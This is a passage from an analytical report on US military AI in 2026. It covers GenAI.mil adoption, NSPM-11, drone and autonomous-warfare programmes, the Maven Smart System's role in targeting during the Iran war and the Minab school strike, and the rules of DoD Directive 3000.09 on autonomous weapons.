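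Two press reports give much higher figures for regular use. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes 1.5 million daily users in June, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's figure of half a million three months later. The 1.5 million is more likely a running total. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's claim, made in the same week that Mazol gave 1.7 million as the total. Both figures can be right only if the two officials counted users differently. Half a million is the most useful figure, and it is still a large increase from early 2025, when by Mazol's account about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly on models built in-house.

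The counts of AI agents are even less precise. In April an official said staff had created 100,000 agents, but in May Stanley testified that 60,000 were deployed. By late June the Department of Defense was reporting "hundreds of thousands". Some of the difference may come from counting agents created rather than agents in use. None of these figures measures how accurate the agents were.

The arrival of ChatGPT shows how far the department is from its 30-day target. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the company's expected start date in June, but the service started on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes months of that time to security testing. Later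 versions may arrive faster, because bringing in a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already on the network. The delay also shows that security staff were still doing thorough checks eight months into a campaign to remove barriers.

Mazol told the September conference that the department would next put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. Limited computing power may slow this. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley told the same audience, adding that the whole industry was short of it. He wants the department to match the size of the model to each task, because the largest models cost more to run.

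Stanley's longer-term answer is a set of data centres he calls the AI Arsenal. National centres drawing at least 100 megawatts each would train large models on classified data, and regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to local needs. Portable units of up to one megawatt would go with the forces and are meant to work even when cut off from any network. He presented the plan to Congress in May as a project under development, with the department using existing commercial capacity in the meantime.

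Other parts of the department are running smaller experiments. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial of AI for classifying and declassifying documents. US Special Operations Command has ordered a prototype to help plan joint campaigns, according to *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). The command used an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Stanley told Congress that CDAO had cut the time to award such agreements from years to as little as 45 days. This is a real improvement on the old problem of slow procurement, though a faster contract does not guarantee a useful product.

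### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adopting AI faster, adapting commercial and open-source technology, assuring that systems are reliable and controllable, and holding commanders and agency heads accountable. It replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework listing forbidden uses.

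The main order on buying AI gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement processes. Trump wanted them to bring in the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers, and to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. He also ordered:

- a plan within 90 days for giving agencies enough computing power, including highly secure AI facilities and a range for testing AI
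- shared exchanges of data and models, so that agencies with similar missions need not each build their own
- standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security
- a training curriculum for staff, and a reserve of outside specialists whom the government could call on

Another order required Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, is harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum's text partly supports this charge. Biden's framework named specific things that agencies could not do, whereas Trump's memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful"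 surveillance, which the law already forbids.

But Trump still requires "rigorous" testing of every AI system that the agencies adopt, and he asks for research on making AI more controllable. A presidential order outranks a cabinet secretary's memo, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board presumably cannot eliminate testing altogether. Neither document specifies how much testing is enough. That will depend on the standard methods, which agencies had until 3 October to submit to the White House for review.

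### Drones, combat aircraft and a new command

The Pentagon is now buying far more uncrewed weapons than the few thousand that Replicator aimed for. In its Drone Dominance Program, companies' small drones compete for orders in rounds called "Gauntlets". Skycutter, a British company, won the first, as DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports. After the second, in September, the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). As Replicator showed, a plan to buy weapons does not mean soldiers have them yet. The total can also include drones with little AI, such as small attack drones that a soldier steers by watching a video feed.

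The Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters and carry weapons or sensors. Software flies the jets while a person assigns their tasks. General Atomics flew the first prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril flew a competing prototype, the YFQ-44A, that October. The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026. It wants more aircraft in a fight without buying as many crewed fighters or risking as many pilots.

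Responsibility for uncrewed systems has moved repeatedly. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting portfolio manager" for both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) gives his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

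The command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army, Navy and Air Force's powers to buy equipment and develop their own people. US Special Operations Command already has such powers. Each service will also set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

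For now the command exists mainly as a planning team called Project Agincourt. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, runs the team and reports directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page schedule that West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, issued on 30 November. The services were to receive directions on careers in robotics by 4 December. The team will confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month, and the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The target for initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work, is 1 October 2027.

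The schedule depends partly on Congress. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation in law. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A headquarters could then open on time, but it might lack some of the powers Hegseth announced, because he can delegate only those he already has.

The approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon cost. Stanley described the reverse case to Congress, in which American forces fire a missile worth millions of dollars at a $20,000 drone. A single buyer with a large budget could help by ordering in quantity and changing designs quickly. But Hegseth has now reorganised drone programmes three times in little more than a year, and each change takes time from the people who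 are supposed to deliver the drones.

### What the budget figures include

The Pentagon has no single budget for AI. Congress funds programmes such as aircraft, ships, research and software, so any total for AI depends on how much of each is counted. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, though much of that was for engines, airframes and hulls rather than AI itself. About $9.4 billion of the request was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, and the rest was mainly for vessels, ground vehicles and software.

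Congress had already provided about $150 billion for defence outside the normal budget through the July 2025 tax and spending law, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. This included $678 million to speed up the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Hegseth's January memo relies on the law for quick funding. The money can be spent over several years, so adding all of it to the fiscal 2026 request would overstate what the department had for that year.

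The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which inherited Replicator's original drones, has a plan worth about $55 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to SamSearch's *DoD Grants Shield AI Contract for LUCAS Drone Autonomous Software Integration*, a page on a website for government contractors. This is roughly four times the entire department's fiscal 2026 request for autonomy, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 2026 request covers autonomy spending across the armed services, while the 2027 figure is one group's plan for autonomous combat systems. Congress decides how much of that plan to fund.

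Such a budget mixes spending on hardware and AI, as one project involving the group shows. SamSearch reports that the Pentagon hired Shield AI to put its Hivemind software on LUCAS drones so that they could operate as a swarm, with a demonstration due in autumn 2026. The Pentagon would have to pay for the drones with or without Hivemind. Neither the $13.4 billion nor the $55 billion figure shows how much the Pentagon spends on language models, which it buys mainly through software and computing contracts.

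## How does AI help choose targets, and what happened in the war with Iran?

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. It was the first war in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main software was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google left. On the first morning of the war, missiles that were almost certainly American destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. People have argued ever since about whether the software contributed to the strike.

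### How the Maven Smart System works

Palantir's system collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other information, and shows them on one display, which the military calls a common operating picture. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this information. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the process at a Palantir conference on 12 March, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) outlines the main steps.

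Computer vision searches the images for objects such as vehicles, which was Project Maven's original task in 2017. The system then combines reports about the same object. If a satellite image shows a truck and a receiver picks up a radar signal from the same spot, the truck may well belong to an air defence battery, which neither report would establish alone. Analysts still need to check the results. Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by the Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then.

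The military usually knows about bases, factories and other fixed sites years before a war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of them. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. An image can show that a building exists, but often not what people use it for, so software that draws on the database depends on what someone previously recorded about the building's use.

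Maven is a single program that covers most of the kill chain. For each target, it identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander can choose a plan by clicking on a screen.

Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that many more people could use the system once they could question it in ordinary language. Klare reports that a commander can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Ranking targets by importance takes more judgement than recognising a truck, and outsiders cannot tell how well the system does it, because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in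 Iran. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

People decide whether to strike. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The procedure is the same whether a person or a program suggested the target. The Decoder reports that target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional.

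### Operation Epic Fury

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to press reports that Pigman cites, and 5,500 by 11 March. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. These figures average about 460 targets a day up to 11 March and about 290 after that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

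Officials have confirmed on the record that AI played a part. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. He said on 11 March that "advanced AI tools" were helping his forces sift data, and that some processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he added. Stanley also spoke on the record when he described Maven the next day.

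The more specific claims come from anonymous sources, who told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance while planners prepared the campaign. Two of them said that combining Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to select targets in Iran.

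The Decoder also repeats earlier reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is easily confused with the number US forces struck that day. Even if both figures are right, some of the targets struck may have come from older lists.

The United States had been preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Israeli military has said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and two people told the Post that many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence. Staff added hundreds more targets in the last weeks before the attack. Officials do not appear to have said how many targets were prepared before the war. This makes it hard to tell how much AI contributed to the first day's strikes, because a force with a finished list and enough aircraft and missiles can strike a thousand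 sites in a day without AI.

### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school had two floors, with boys downstairs and girls upstairs. It shared a block with Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. When news of the war arrived, the staff closed the school and began telephoning parents. Many parents said they had half an hour or less before the missiles hit. Iranian accounts differ on when the strike happened. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., while a teacher who survived remembered the first missile at about 11:16.

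Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has collected accounts from survivors and rescuers. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, and that the second missile hit that area. Some sources report a third missile. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) describes an apparent precision strike on the neighbouring military complex, with the school among the buildings hit. The missiles probably hit where they were aimed, so the mistake was in the choice of building.

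Estimates of the number of dead vary:

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | At least 175 | Many of them children |
| Fatemeh Mohajerani, Iranian government spokeswoman | 182 | 168 pupils and 14 teachers and other staff |
| Ebrahim Taheri, Minab county prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
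| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger |

The lower figures have the best support. The prosecutor reduced an earlier official count of 168 after a detailed investigation, and Airwars reached almost the same lower number by matching names and families across dozens of sources. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, although many early reports called the school a girls' school. AP (2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

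### A database entry that nobody corrected

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post and outside experts show that a wall separated it from the base by 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth in 2017. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that the data the DIA passed to Centcom still labelled the building as a military target. Centcom officers then used the data to set the coordinates for the strike. One person told the Post that the approved target was listed as a factory.

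An analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder summarises its findings. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

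The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, separate entrances and play area were already there. Anyone who compared even these old pictures with the label should have doubted the label.

Three sources told CNN that, before the war, targeting staff had also repeatedly received alerts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether the platform was Maven.

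People familiar with the targeting process had already described a similar problem to the Washington Post in March. They thought the volume of targets might have overwhelmed Centcom's analysts, and that older targets might not have been vetted again. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it ordered the optional vetting of the intelligence behind them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

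### The investigation

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. Video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and he called the Tomahawk "very generic", although Iran has none. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. By then the military had opened a formal investigation, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). By June Trump was saying that "mistakes are made".

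The formal investigation took much longer. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review, though one source said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026), senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent another such strike. They wrote that, if the reported toll was right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

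In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators concluded that US forces had targeted the school building itself, possibly without knowing it was a school, rather than hitting it by accident during an attack on the base, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. But the mission also considered the school "clearly identifiable" and thought the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

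In October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, a small and openly critical outlet. On 20 October, almost eight months after the strike, Hegseth told reporters that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would release the results when the time came, according to *Хегсет* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

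### Was AI to blame?

No public evidence suggests that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building. The false label was probably in the database years before the war. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role.

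But software can pass on an error it did not create. If Maven took the school's entry from the database, attached precise coordinates and ranked it among the day's targets, an officer might have mistaken an old label for a current finding. Klare reports that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also considers AI's role unclear. Crust News reports that Bloomberg's account of the unpublished investigation lists "overreliance on AI" alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Overreliance is a human error, so this account is compatible with blaming people. Maven's records might show whether it recommended the school and what the approving officer saw, but the Pentagon has not released them.

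Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for what happened at Minab. Satellite images, officials and anonymous sources quoted by several news organisations all support it. Outdated data also contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when target databases did not show that the embassy had moved. But outdated data cannot explain everything about Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform had flagged that old intelligence needed checking, and senior officials chose not to wait for the check.

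Haste may explain that choice, but mainly haste before the war. The missiles reached the school within about two hours of the first attacks, so staff had almost certainly approved the target in advance. The United States and Israel chose when to start, and they could have postponed the attack or left unchecked sites off the list. AI may have added to the pressure indirectly. Maven can rank targets in seconds, but analysts still had to correct the database by hand, so faster software could lengthen the list without making its entries more reliable.

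Humans were still responsible for the decision to attack. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the group's Washington director, Sarah Yager, argues that the strike therefore "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. Amnesty International USA says that the Trump administration had cut the Pentagon's programmes for reducing civilian harm.

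The most likely explanation is therefore that people and institutions failed to correct or recheck old data, and AI may have made this failure worse. Better software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to review. Such a check might catch a playground beside a supposed naval building. But officials had reportedly bypassed existing alerts, so a new one would help only if commanders could not approve the target until someone had resolved the alert.

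### Speed, accuracy and a stronger enemy

US forces struck hundreds of targets a day for more than five weeks while using AI in their planning. The later weeks are better evidence of Maven's usefulness than the first day, because staff then had to assess damage and choose new targets. Klare reports that American officials value this speed because it lets them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran can rebuild them. It is uncertain how much of the pace is due to AI. Pigman assumes that Maven played a central role, but there is no way to compare the campaign with the same one fought without it, and the number of aircraft and missiles available also limits the pace.

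The totals do not show how accurate the targeting was. The White House claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, while the New York Times and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a US strike on a sports centre in Lamerd was a war crime. Even an error rate of 1% would mean about 130 wrongly chosen sites. There was at least one grave error, at Minab, but calculating an error rate would require an independent check of a representative sample of strikes, including those on remote or empty buildings that attracted no attention. The 60% figure from 2024 cannot be used instead, because it measures how well software identifies objects before people check the results, whereas the error at Minab was in a written record.

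Maven would face a harder test in a war with China or Russia. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian interviewed by the Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. China and Russia could also use electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons to deprive Maven of the data it needs. A wrong database entry could also have much worse consequences than in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. The United States struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets there. A similar list for China could include some of the radars and networks shared with nuclear forces that Trinkunas and Lin warn about, and the database might not show that they are shared.

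## What do US rules require of autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets standards for design and testing and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before the military can field them. The directive dates from November 2012, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, although many people, including some Pentagon officials, believe it does one or the other. The directive does not cover the Maven Smart System, because Maven recommends targets but does not attack them.

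### Who selects the target?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they do not need a person's permission to attack, but a person can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

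A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target without help. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count. An officer who sends a drone to destroy a formation he has picked out is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends it to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley is using an autonomous weapon.

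Public debate uses different terms. A human "in the loop" decides on each target, and a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these roughly to semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The directive permits both. If senior officials approve, it also permits weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

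Officials have often said, wrongly, that US policy requires a human in the loop. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders had treated the approval process as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

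Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He called the changes from the 2012 version fairly minor and said the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

### "Appropriate" human judgement

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The time available to decide, for example, may range from seconds for a crew defending a ship from missiles to days for a commander planning an attack.

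People can also exercise this judgement before they launch the weapon. A commander who chooses the weapon, the search area, the time limit and the type of target has made several decisions about the use of force, even if he makes none after launch. The main moral dispute over autonomous weapons is whether those earlier decisions are enough, and the directive leaves officials to settle it case by case. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns.

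Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and look for unexpected behaviour.

But the directive sets no maximum error rate. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. According to the glossary, this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is sensible, since no weapon is free of error, but it makes the safeguard depend on what officials will accept. The safeguard also depends on good testing, and Hegseth has sharply cut the staff of the office that oversees operational tests.

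### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

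At the earlier review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing it. They consider how the weapon selects targets, the risk it poses to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they want evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions and that its operators understand its limits. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so experimental weapons used in operations need this review too.

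None of the listed criteria covers how an enemy might interpret an attack by the weapon. A working group advises the reviewers on "the full range of relevant DoD interests", which could include the risk of escalation, but the directive does not require the reviewers to assess that risk. A weapon could therefore meet every listed criterion and still be likely to hit a radar that the enemy uses to warn of nuclear attack.

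Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel
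- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might

These weapons must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing and human judgement.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that, since 1974, American lawyers have examined whether new weapons could be used lawfully. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might be able to relax the testing rules, but probably not drop them.

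The directive, the Pentagon's best-known safeguard on autonomy, does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A program that chose its own targets inside an enemy's computer networks would not need approval under the directive, even if it could disable a power grid or a military command network, though other rules may govern it.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement that it has not. Some projects might produce one, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

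### A defence gun, a loitering munition and a targeting program

A ship's gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages targets without an operator's approval. The crew can switch it off, which makes it operator-supervised. Because it also targets missiles and defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave little time to react, it is exempt from senior review. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy reprogrammed the gun to target people. On an uncrewed ship, the gun would be exempt only while a remote operator could intervene. If it were meant to keep firing after an enemy had jammed the radio link, it would presumably need senior review.

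A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself attacking it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars. An American officer who launched such a weapon against any air defence radar in a district would be selecting a type of target, not a specific group of targets, so the weapon would be autonomous. No exemption would apply, because it attacks instead of defending, and it would need both senior reviews. The reviewers could approve it after considering, among other things, whether it might attack a civilian radar and whether it would reliably stop searching if it found nothing in time.

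Many loitering munitions avoid the reviews because of how people use them. Early versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing contact with the operator, but the operator had already chosen the target. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack. The directive requires the reviews for any weapon with a mode in which it is intended to act autonomously, even if operators usually leave that mode off. Commanders need approval to change an exempt weapon's use in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

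The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can still be hard to apply. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A human selected the group that each tank belonged to, but the drones may be unable to distinguish those tanks from others nearby. If the drones then attack any tank in the area, they are attacking a type of target, which the glossary treats as autonomous. A weapon that was semi-autonomous when the commander launched it could therefore become autonomous before it attacks.

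The directive appears not to cover a program like Maven, which ranks targets, suggests a weapon for each and waits for a commander to choose. The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that people still use the term "weapon system" for the drone or missile that delivers the force. The program also does not engage targets, because a commander decides and another unit fires. Under the directive, the commander would still be selecting the targets even if he approved every suggestion within seconds.

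As a result, software that ranks targets inside a drone's control system must meet the directive's standards for testing and clear controls, because it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Software that does the same job on a screen at headquarters is exempt from those standards, even though it may influence hundreds of strikes a day rather than one.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

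CSIS argues that the directive should cover software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and decides when to strike. The directive defines autonomy by function, and this software selects and engages targets even though a separate drone carries the explosive. A rule that covered only the drone would leave out the software that makes the decision. CSIS expects such software to operate without a human in the loop soon, and says that treating it as a weapon system would also require changes in doctrine and training.

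CSIS's proposal has two versions. Its formal definition covers any agent, whether in a munition or in software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would include a program that gave drones their orders directly, but would still exclude Maven as long as a commander had to approve each strike. CSIS also suggests covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven and perhaps map software and intelligence databases.

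There is a good case for extending the directive to software that recommends targets, since a person who approves a target may rely heavily on the program's description of it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The directive's data rules would also be useful for such software. They require weapons to use data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, and reviewers must confirm before fielding that someone is monitoring changes in the data a weapon receives. The best-supported explanation for the strike at Minab is an outdated database entry. Extending these rules to Maven would not by itself have corrected the entry, but it would have given officials a reason to ask how old the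 data were.

The main objection to this process is that developers may update targeting software every few weeks, and three senior officials could not review each version twice. Wood and Hamilton describe this problem for weapons that use machine learning. Developers want to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but small changes in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. The directive requires a new senior review only when a modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one, which is hard to judge for a retrained model.

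A compromise would be to treat targeting software like a semi-autonomous weapon, exempting it from the senior reviews but requiring it to meet the standards for testing, data and controls. This seems better than full review or no review, because it focuses on whether the software gives commanders reliable information.

### An update due in September 2026

Memorandum 11's 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell on 3 September. President Trump also ordered a yearly review. According to Small Wars Journal, one aim of the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons stay within the chain of command and operational authorities. Neither order determines whether the rules will become stricter or looser.

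By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without releasing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

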